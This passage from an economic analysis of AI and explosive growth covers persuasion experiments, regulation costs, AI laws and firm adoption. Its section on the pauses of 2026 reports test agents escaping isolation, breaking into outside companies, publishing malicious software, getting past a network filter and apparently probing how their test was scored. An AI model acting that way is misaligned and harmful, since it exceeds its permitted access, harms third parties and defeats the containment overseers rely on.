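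In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated the position again. The persuader was either an AI or a person, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The human persuaders included ordinary people, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers, who prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes.

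In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinions by about 14 points more than the neutral conversation did. Skilled people, and an AI that the researchers slowed down, did worse:

| Persuader | Points fewer than the AI |
|---|---|
| Championship debaters | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 4.2 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written at key moments, but they still lost to it at full speed. They matched it only when it was slowed down, which suggests that its advantage came from volume. The full-speed AI wrote 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed version. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally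 persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

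Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

These results are strong evidence that AI can influence opinion in a text conversation, but much weaker evidence that it could change a law. Participants were paid to take part, while a voter can close the window. A shift of 1.9 points on a scale of agreement is not a gain of 1.9% of the vote. Many of the rules that would slow AI come from licensing boards and hospital committees, whose members know one another, whereas the experiments tested only persuasion between strangers.

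Clancy's point about rival political parties applies here too. If the medical profession and the AI companies both use AI to argue about licensing, their efforts may cancel out.

The contest would be even only if both sides had equally good AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI companies could decide which positions their models will argue for, so they might gain influence even if every campaign had equal access. This matters most when the disputed rule is about AI. But cheap AI persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete against rich opponents, including AI companies.

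Clancy objects that Besiroglu assumes a very powerful AI. The persuasion experiments answer only part of this objection. Existing models persuade people by text better than experts do, so AI can affect politics before it can do most jobs. But Besiroglu's main point depends on labour losing its value, and the experiments provide no evidence about that.

### Growth by force

In his Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond takes explosive growth to imply violations of property rights and a change of regime, which would go far beyond a friendlier legislature. He doesn't say what the violations would look like. A government might, for example, seize farms for power stations without a hearing, or let AI companies use patient records against the wishes of the people who have rights over them.

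If a government violated property rights, the effect on growth would depend on whose rights it violated. Parliament made investment easier by simplifying claims to English land, while the Stuart kings' late repayments gave people a reason not to lend. The owners of a data centre might welcome a government taking a neighbour's farm for a power line, but they would also have to consider whether it might take their data centre.

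A government could protect investors while ignoring everyone else. China grew very quickly while infringing foreign patents and copyrights. A country with that kind of regime might grow faster than a democracy that waits for every hearing, but people who would rather keep their rights could reasonably accept slower growth.

### An economy that no longer needs its people

Carvalho describes a worse outcome, in which institutions break down and the growth never happens. He calls this a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be very bad, and accepts that AI could bring great abundance instead.

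In his story, Western governments begin with reform. They exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy, intellectual property and data protection, and help to finance and guard them, because they want to stay ahead of China and need growth to pay for pensions and health care. In the US, those two make up most of the $79.5 trillion in unfunded obligations that the Treasury projects over 75 years. With lighter rules and cheaper capital, the AI companies buy energy suppliers, chip makers and other businesses, or charge their customers so much that they take most of the customers' profits. This moves more and more of the economy outside the old laws.

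Carvalho argues that European elites accepted wider voting rights and public services largely because they feared unrest and depended on healthy, educated workers. If AI and robots did the work, their owners would no longer need everyone else, so they would lose these reasons to make concessions, and nothing would force them to pay for a universal basic income.

The richest families might even leave the market. Today a family that owns a car factory sells cars, spends the profit on food, cooks and cleaners, and pays tax along the way. With good enough robots, it could use the factory to make household robots and have them grow its food. There would be no sales to tax, so the state would struggle to pay for what remained of its services.

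Meanwhile, people would lose skills. AlphaCode, a programming system made by Google DeepMind, at first matched the median entrant in coding contests, and in 2023 an improved version beat 85% of entrants. Carvalho thinks a student who reads about this is less likely to learn to code. The next generation of programmers would then be weaker, so the same system might beat 95% of them, and companies would have more reason to replace them. He expects the damage to spread, because people who leave one task to AI may get worse at related ones, and students learn less when their classmates know less. Where few people have jobs, children also see fewer examples of steady work. AI might then match human workers partly because the workers had become less skilled.

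Carvalho argues that these changes may prevent a growth take-off and could even shrink output dramatically. A machine that replaces a worker without doing the job any better adds little to output.

The early part of this story would tend to raise growth. A lightly regulated AI sector that absorbs the rest of the economy is close to what people who expect explosive growth have in mind. The later steps would therefore have to prevent explosive growth, and each has a weakness.

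As the families retreated from the market, GDP would miss some of the output, because it mostly counts what people sell. Statisticians try to include food that families grow for themselves, but they leave out families' own cooking and cleaning. If robots took over those chores, measured output would fall even though the families were no poorer. Measured growth might then stay below 30% while the machines produced more than ever, almost all of it for a small elite.

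The loss of skills would reduce output while the economy still needed people, but not once machines could do every task. Suppose people do only the reserved tasks and machines do everything else in almost unlimited quantities. Under the formula Erdil and Besiroglu use for complementary tasks, output is then proportional to the amount of work people do, so halving their productivity halves output. A collapse in skills would therefore slow growth most during a long transition with many reserved tasks, when licensing laws would also be slowing growth.

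Carvalho's historical precedents are also weak, because neither shows what a new technology does on its own. He compares the collapse to what colonialism did to indigenous societies, and cites the fall in literacy after the end of the Western Roman Empire. But the colonial powers took land and children, and the Western Empire lost its territory to invaders.

Hammond gives another reason to doubt that such an economy would grow for long. People have to buy what the machines make, and if the owners spent all their income on more machines, he argues, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Central banks and governments can normally correct a shortage of spending, but in Carvalho's story the government has lost much of its revenue and no longer needs to care whether most people can buy anything. New machines count as output too, so growth could still be rapid until the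 owners stopped wanting more of them.

Much of the concentration of economic power also depends on AI staying expensive to build. Carvalho was writing a few days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that made cheap, capable AI look more likely. If many firms could build good models, none of them could charge very high prices or threaten to cut off a country's access. But people with money would still need fewer workers, so he thinks the political danger would remain.

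Carvalho considers it unwise and nearly impossible to slow AI down. Instead, he wants competition authorities to limit how much of the economy any person or company controls, and democracies outside the United States to build their own AI. He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its council members. Governments would have to act before the AI companies were strong enough to stop them. He expects the companies' lobbying and legal challenges to be the main obstacle to the new competition policy.

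## What regulation has done to growth and to AI so far

Carvalho fears that governments will restrain AI companies too late, while others fear they will restrain them too much. Governments have regulated older technologies for decades, and economists have tried to measure the cost. The record on AI is much shorter, though it grew a good deal in 2026.

### Counting the rules

The best-known estimate for the United States comes from *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (2020), by Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto. They calculate that if federal rules had stayed at their 1980 level, output would have grown about 0.8 percentage points a year faster between 1980 and 2012, and yearly output would have been $4 trillion higher by 2012.

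To get this figure, Coffey and his co-authors measured the amount of regulation using RegData, a database from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours lighter regulation. RegData's software counts each "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited" in the text of the rules as one restriction, and estimates which industries each rule affects. They then fitted a growth model in which regulation changes how much firms invest in new knowledge, and this investment raises later growth, and ran it with the 1980 rules left in place.

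Other methods produce very different estimates. John Dawson and John Seater counted the pages of the federal code and concluded that growth would have been 2.2 points a year higher if the code had stayed at its 1949 length. By 2011, the economy would have been more than three times its actual size. That is hard to believe, since it implies that a country at the technological frontier could have grown by more than 5% a year for six decades.

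McLaughlin and Wong (2024), in *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth*, compared American states. Their main estimate is that a 10% increase in restrictions lowers a state's yearly growth by 0.37 percentage points, when the average state grew by 2.39%. A simple comparison of rules and growth shows a difference of only about 0.02 points for the same 10%, which could easily be chance. They argue that this comparison is misleading because a state with slow growth may respond by cutting its rules.

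McLaughlin and Wong use each state's age to estimate the effect of regulation on growth. The economist Mancur Olson held that stable societies gradually accumulate interest groups that lobby for restrictions. Older states should therefore have more rules for reasons unrelated to their present growth, and they do have more. The estimate uses only the differences in regulation that a state's age predicts.

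This works only if a state's age affects its growth solely through its rules. Younger states are mostly in the West, and they may be growing because people want to move there. McLaughlin and Wong tested this by using longitude in place of age. The estimate became statistically insignificant, which they take as reassurance, but it was somewhat larger than before, so the test doesn't rule out a western boom as the explanation. They also had only 77 observations, and age is a weak predictor of the number of rules by the usual standard.

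The effect also looks suspiciously large. The most regulated state in the data has nine times as many restrictions as the least regulated one. At the headline rate, this difference alone would slow its growth by about eight percentage points a year, but growth rates across all states and years in the data span only seven points.

Deregulation in the Canadian province of British Columbia is closer to an experiment. After a decade of poor growth, the province adopted a limit on regulation in 2001 and removed over a third of its rules within three years. Coffey and McLaughlin (2022), in *Regulation and Economic Growth*, found that its growth rate then rose by about 25% relative to the other provinces. The comparison assumes that nothing else set British Columbia apart in those years, and an ordinary recovery from a bad decade would look much the same.

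The legal scholar Jodi Short objects to measuring regulation by counting words. In *Cutting Through the Rhetoric of Cutting Red Tape* (The Regulatory Review, 2018), she points out that a rule telling mine operators to put the right telephone number on a form counts the same as one requiring elaborate safety measures in the mine. Some of the counted words bind the government and protect firms from it, others come with a "no" or "not" that cancels the duty, and many belong to rules that nobody enforces. A count also leaves out the benefits to regulated firms, such as the cheaper capital available to companies in countries that police their stock markets well.

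Errors like these might cancel out when researchers follow one industry over time, but they make it hard to say what a 10% increase means. Studies that use the database also reach different conclusions. *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) used RegData to study why Americans start fewer firms and change jobs less than they once did, and found that rising federal regulation could not explain the trend.

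Regulation probably slows growth, and Coffey and his co-authors' estimate of 0.8 percentage points is a reasonable upper guess for the United States. The gap between 3% and 30% growth is 27 points, about 34 times as large.

Regulation may, however, remove a fraction of potential growth rather than a fixed number of percentage points. US output grew by a little under 3% a year between 1980 and 2012, so on the same estimate federal rules removed between a fifth and a quarter of potential growth. If rules removed the same share from an economy capable of growing 30% a year, it would still grow by about 23%. They would have to remove nine-tenths of its potential growth to bring it down to 3%.

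The past economic costs of regulation can also understate its future costs, because a rule that reserves work for people costs the economy little until a machine can do that work. Counting restrictions would miss this increase, because the number of rules stays the same. Industries where strict rules applied to a working technology are therefore a better guide to future costs than national averages.

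### Nuclear power

One reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, without detectable harm to anyone's health. Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) reports that orders for new reactors dried up in the following years. Regulators widened licensing requirements after this and later accidents, and the report calls the wider requirements "one of many factors" in the rising cost of reactors.

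The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites an engineering firm's estimate that the cost of labour on a plant rose by 18.7% a year from 1976 to 1988, while the cost of materials rose by 7.7% and prices in general by 5.5%. After inflation, labour became about four times as expensive over those twelve years, and materials became less than a third more expensive. Over half of the labour bill went to professionals such as engineers, supervisors and quality inspectors.

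*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes 72% of the increase in plant costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, which are spending on things other than the plant's own equipment and construction. This suggests that regulation contributed, since it brings inspectors and paperwork.

But a badly run building site needs more supervisors too. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that the cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase. Workers at recent plants got much less done per hour than the industry had expected.

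People who argue about the remaining share often have a stake in the answer. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* describes an odd reversal among American progressives, in which supporters of nuclear power say regulation has barely raised its cost and opponents say regulation has made it more expensive. The institute thinks the opponents are right about the cost.

Growth in American electricity use also slowed. Use had doubled about every ten years until the early 1970s and then grew much more slowly, so utilities needed fewer plants of any kind. According to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, the reactors that opened in the 1980s were ones that regulators had approved before 1977. New projects had therefore slowed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

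Nuclear power later faced a cheaper competitor in natural gas. Since 2000, US generation from gas has more than tripled while nuclear output has stayed level. In the second part of *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke explains that reactors are expensive to build but cheap to run, while gas plants are the reverse, so borrowing costs matter much more for reactors. He thinks uneven federal regulation of the two fuels is also a big part of the divergence. The two explanations are connected because each extra year of review or rebuilding adds a year of interest on a very large loan. Even a modest rule can therefore be expensive for a reactor but cheap for a gas plant.

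Investors also remember cost overruns. The two newest large American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were the most expensive the country has built, although the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future* attributes much of the increase to one-off problems. When it was published, more than 60 large reactors were under construction worldwide, none of them in the United States.

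The AEI analysis takes other countries' success with nuclear power as proof that the American cost increase was a policy choice. China's nuclear output rose by almost 800% in two decades, from a low base. This shows that physics did not make reactors unaffordable. It doesn't isolate the effect of safety rules, because China also has cheaper labour, state lenders, fast-growing demand and crews that move from one similar reactor to the next.

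*Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes how recent court decisions, legislation and executive orders are changing the way the United States licenses nuclear reactors. If costs fall sharply under the new rules, the case against the old ones will be stronger. Either way, a rich country kept strict rules on a working technology for more than forty years.

That counts against the view that valuable technologies always get adopted, but the country gave up only a little growth. Energy is only about 5% of spending on inputs, so halving the price of all energy would have raised output once, by roughly 3%.

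### Drug approval

Medicines allow a clearer comparison, because the United States tightened its rules in 1962 and a similar country did not follow at once. Until then, American companies had to show regulators only that a new drug was safe. Congress added a requirement for evidence from controlled trials that the drug worked, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in other countries, had caused thousands of birth defects.

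Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards, and he blamed the law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested that explanation in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules in the 1960s. During the decade, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain.

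By this comparison, the American law roughly doubled the cost of finding a new drug, and causes common to both countries tripled it. Britain also became somewhat stricter after thalidomide, so regulation may account for slightly more than a doubling.

The shared causes persisted. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of roughly eighty-fold. The 1962 law produced only a short dip below the trend. They attribute part of the decline to demand, since a new medicine has to be better than the old ones, which are often good and, once their patents expire, very cheap.

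The drop in new drugs also did not mean an equal drop in useful ones. When American authorities reviewed about 3,400 products from before 1962, they found that about 30% did not work.

Costs rose in both industries under strict rules, which explain a good part of the cost but not all of it. The drug law seems to have caused a one-time increase that roughly doubled the cost of invention, while something else made invention steadily harder.

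AI could change this arithmetic, because a large workforce of AI researchers might reverse the steady decline. The required trials would then make up more of the remaining cost. But a requirement that doubles the cost of invention would not keep an economy at 3% growth if everything else about invention became ten times cheaper.

### The laws on AI

Governments have regulated AI much less than nuclear reactors or drugs. The broadest law is the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies that develop general-purpose models to document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also look for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. Governments could use a similar threshold to limit training, but the Act does not ban training above this one. Since August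 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide sales.

The Act's stricter rules cover high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants or reading medical scans. They require careful testing, records and a human who can overrule the system. They were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If the hypothetical hospital were in Europe, the Act's rules on its scan reader would not apply for at least another year.

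The delay slightly supports the view that rules will give way. The EU postponed the duties because it wanted its companies to be more competitive and because the technical standards they needed to comply were late. But it did not repeal the duties, and older European laws on medical devices and employment still apply to the same systems.

As of early October 2026, the United States has no general federal law on AI, so the binding rules come from the states. California requires the developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. These laws add the cost of a few lawyers, engineers and reports to a training run, which is very little for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

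In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety (Forbes, *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

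A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such talks would have to come before any joint limit on training, but the two governments had not agreed on a limit, and Beijing's statement used a different name for the talks.

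None of these measures caps the size of a training run, how many chips a company may buy or how many AI workers it may use. Local resistance to data centres has done more than any of them to restrict the physical inputs that explosive growth would need.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies did more than the law required after their own systems alarmed them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents got out of the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined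 the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

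Both companies then stopped some of their work. Much of it was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

| Company | What it stopped | Preceding incident | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Hugging Face attack | Until 28 August |
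| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September | Until it had additional safeguards |

The first two entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic gave its own account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported the last pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) and linked it to agents probing US government websites during the summer. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, instead gave the escape of 20 September as the trigger. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its new safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release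 in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits people had set for it in internal tests.

Company announcements don't show how much computing stood idle. A company that stops one training run can use the same chips for customers or other research, so the pauses may have reduced total computing use only slightly.

There is no sign that spending fell. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, and in July Amazon and Alphabet raised their planned spending. In late August, after the first pauses, the chip maker Nvidia forecast sales of $108 billion for the following quarter, up from $96 billion.

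Companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic released new ones on 1 and 22 September. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level for hacking ability in its safety rules, and two days later it began offering the model to selected customers. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. GPT-6.1 Astra was the clearest case of a model being kept from customers who would otherwise have had it.

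The pauses persuaded some executives that one company should not have to stop alone. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside the companies, an industry-wide agreement on the speed of progress, and then cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had, on its own, delayed a model over safety.

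The proposal begins with evaluators and leaves the speed of development for later because a company can accept an inspector without losing customers, but would lose them to competitors if it slowed down alone. Anthropic had acknowledged this competitive pressure in February, when it dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

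### Why a society might choose to go slower

Economists have begun to ask how fast a society should want to grow when the technology might be dangerous. Growth forecasters often treat restraint as an obstacle, as if everyone wanted the highest possible growth rate.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones considers how long people should keep developing AI if each year of development raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. They can stop at any time and keep what they have gained.

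One more year raises consumption by 10% for good and puts everything at a 1% risk. It is worth taking as long as

v < g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value people place on a year of life divided by their yearly consumption. With these numbers, g/δ is 10. In the United States today, v is about 6, because people consume about $40,000 a year and their choices about risky jobs and safety equipment imply that they value a year of life at roughly $250,000. Since v is below 10, people should start. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them relative to staying alive, so v rises until it reaches 10.

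How long people continue depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls. If each doubling of consumption brings the same gain in wellbeing, v rises slowly, so people continue for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit falls somewhat faster (a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, which many economists consider realistic), they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, g/δ would be 5, already below 6, and they should never start under either assumption.

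Under the same formula, with explosive growth of 30% a year and a 1% risk, the more cautious society stops after about five years, when its consumption is more than four times as high. Clancy and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth requires it to last a decade, so a society could be capable of explosive growth, want some of it and still choose to stop before meeting their definition.

Jones's conclusions change if AI also cures diseases, because people would then be weighing lives against lives and would accept a much larger risk. His model also assumes that people know the risk, which nobody does.

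In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) start from uncertainty about whether a technology is dangerous. A company can find out by expanding the technology's use or by waiting for more information to emerge. Expanding is risky because it can't be reversed, and waiting delays the gains.

An example shows why the company may choose badly for society. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good, bringing society 10 a year for ten years, or harmful, costing it 8 a year. If everybody starts using it immediately, the expected total is 10. If waiting a year would reveal which it is, society could wait and then use it for the remaining nine years only if it is good, for an expected total of 45. But a company that gets all of the gain and bears only a tenth of the harm expects 46 from going ahead and 45 from waiting, so it goes ahead.

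Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that the regulator limit how far the company may expand in each period and adjust the limit as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose itself, given the information it has. The company probably knows more and is more willing to take risks than society is. If the company goes slower than the limit, it must have learned something that would make society want to slow down too, so the regulator has no reason to interfere. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other kind of rule or tax does better in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much its interests differ from society's.

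They also prove that, for a technology with a finite number of levels, this is the only such policy a regulator would never want to abandon halfway. Under a tax, for example, a company might stop early or push ahead to influence what the regulator does next.

The model has one company and one regulator, and nobody can break the regulator's limit. That limit would not apply to a rival in another country, which is the case Amodei and Altman worry about. Waiting also helps only if people learn from it or use the time to reduce the danger. In the example, a year's wait that revealed nothing would cut society's expected total from 10 to 9.

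Other economists give similar advice, starting from different assumptions. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman favour gradual adoption, with longer delays in dangerous sectors and taxes on AI that fall as its risks become clearer, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a review by Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin (2026) for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation. João Guerreiro and his co-authors would let regulators require a restricted trial before a risky system is released generally. Le Quesne and colleagues conclude that policy should focus more on steering AI than on slowing it.

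The pauses of 2026 partly resembled a speed limit, because new evidence of danger prompted them and OpenAI made the end of its September pause depend on better safeguards. But the companies set these limits themselves, whereas in the model the company wants to go too fast.

### Pace or order

By early October 2026, restraints on AI had mostly changed the order in which things happened and who got access first. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, while the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Google restricted early access to its new model, and Meta delayed one of its own. Europe will apply some duties to large models before it applies others to hospitals and employers.

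The measured pace of AI progress has hardly changed. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a gain of about 16 points a year. The trend since September 2024 had been 14 points a year.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first pauses were too short to show up in the index. Even a two-week pause that stopped all progress would have left the index only about half a point lower. Models released in September had also finished most of their training before the incidents. OpenAI's September pause could have slowed progress more, since it covered the company's most capable models and had no fixed end. Its effect would appear only in models due months later, and only if competitors did not fill the gap.

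The length of a delay affects growth more than the number of rules does. For growth to stay below the explosive threshold while AI took over most work, adoption would have to take one to several decades, depending on how many tasks the law reserved for people. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and the EU's postponed duties, once they take effect, will add supervision without stopping adoption. A country can keep strict rules for forty years, as it can with nuclear power, but the nuclear rules applied to one industry that most people could do without, and cheap gas made them easier to accept.

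## How quickly organizations put AI to use

Even without legal barriers, organizations have to adapt to put AI to use. If every law blocking the hypothetical hospital's scan reader disappeared tomorrow, the hospital would still have to decide who checks the results, retrain its radiologists and connect the system to its records. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this adaptation to take decades. Firms have gone through similar changes before, and the example economists cite most often is the electric motor.

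### Electric motors in old factories

New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. The economic historian Paul David (1990) wrote that an observer in 1900 might well have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

The layout of factories explains much of the delay. According to an essay on the History News Network, a steam-powered factory had several floors stacked around one huge engine, which ran a whole production line through belts that all moved at the same speed. At first, owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the belts, so the work changed little.

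In the 1920s factories began to give each machine its own motor, a system called unit drive. Managers could then place machines in the order work passed through them, and stop one without stopping the rest. Unit drive also saved energy, but Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considered the increase in output from the same workers and equipment more important.

Factory owners were slow to rebuild for electric power because it didn't pay to scrap working plants designed for water or steam, as David explains in a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!). Established practice and money already spent can therefore delay a technology for decades, even when no law restricts it.

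An AI system doesn't need a new building, which should make the change quicker. But firms also have old software, job descriptions and chains of approval that still work and would be expensive to replace. A bank that gives every clerk a chatbot but still requires the same four signatures on each loan has kept its old process, much as the mill owners kept their belts. Some sceptics think electrification and computers have little in common, but *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends David's comparison of the two.

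Many firms seem to have adopted AI so far without reorganizing their work around it. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 3,500 business leaders in 25 countries, and 81% said AI had sped up decisions and their execution. Only 25% used it to transform how their business operates, according to IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026). At some firms, employees work faster but follow the same approval procedures.

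### Why measured productivity can fall first

Reorganization also distorts the statistics. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to redesign its processes and train its staff. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) describes this work as an investment, like buying a new machine, but national statistics miss most of it.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and the firm assigns ten of them to redesign the work. It now makes 90 units with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are producing something useful. A year later all 100 workers return to production, and the new process lets them make 115 units. Measured productivity has risen by 28% in a year, but by 15% from the starting point. On a graph, the dip and the steep rise look like a J. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors corrected for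 this kind of unmeasured investment, related to computer hardware and software, they put the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official figure.

Because of the J-curve, weak productivity figures are not good evidence that AI does little. But the J-curve is weaker grounds for expecting a boom, because a firm that wastes a year on a failed reorganization shows the same dip in measured productivity. It also couldn't keep explosive growth out of the statistics for long. If true output grew by 12% a year and measured output by 2%, firms would have to shift about a tenth of everything they produce into unmeasured reorganization in the first year, and another tenth in the second.

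### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau takes the most regular count, asking employers every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied, shows that the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. Adoption may be speeding up, since the share rose 4.5 points in the first 36 weeks and 2.8 in the next ten, but single readings fluctuate.

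Firms also adopted AI slightly faster than they had predicted. Between December and May, 20 to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By the start of November, 25.0% were using it.

The series has two breaks. Before November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which gave much lower figures. On 19 October 2026, after an executive order, it began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), lists the wordings. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms that did not know whether they used it rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey with the new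 name. The share saying yes hardly changed. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise in firms that did not know.

The Census figure counts firms, so a bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share had reached about 41% by October 2026. Most of this use is narrow, since 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. The survey's response rate was only about 10%, and the firms that answered may differ from those that didn't.

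Other surveys find much wider use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census results with a survey of individuals about their own work. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) counts businesses that pay for an AI product. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of alumni of the bank's own programme for small businesses. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveys 1,719 people at all levels of their organizations.

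| What the survey counts | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US employers using AI in any function (Kent Applied) | October 2026 | 25% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work (Allen) | November 2025 | 41% |
| Businesses paying for an AI product (FRED Blog) | September 2026 | More than half |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives (Yotzov and colleagues) | Published February 2026 | 69% |
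| Alumni of the Goldman Sachs programme (The Tribune) | August 2026 | 86% |
| Organizations of McKinsey's respondents (Tinkoff and colleagues) | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

The Census figure is the best guide to American business as a whole because the Bureau samples from all nonfarm employers. The higher figures mostly describe larger firms or firms with an interest in AI.

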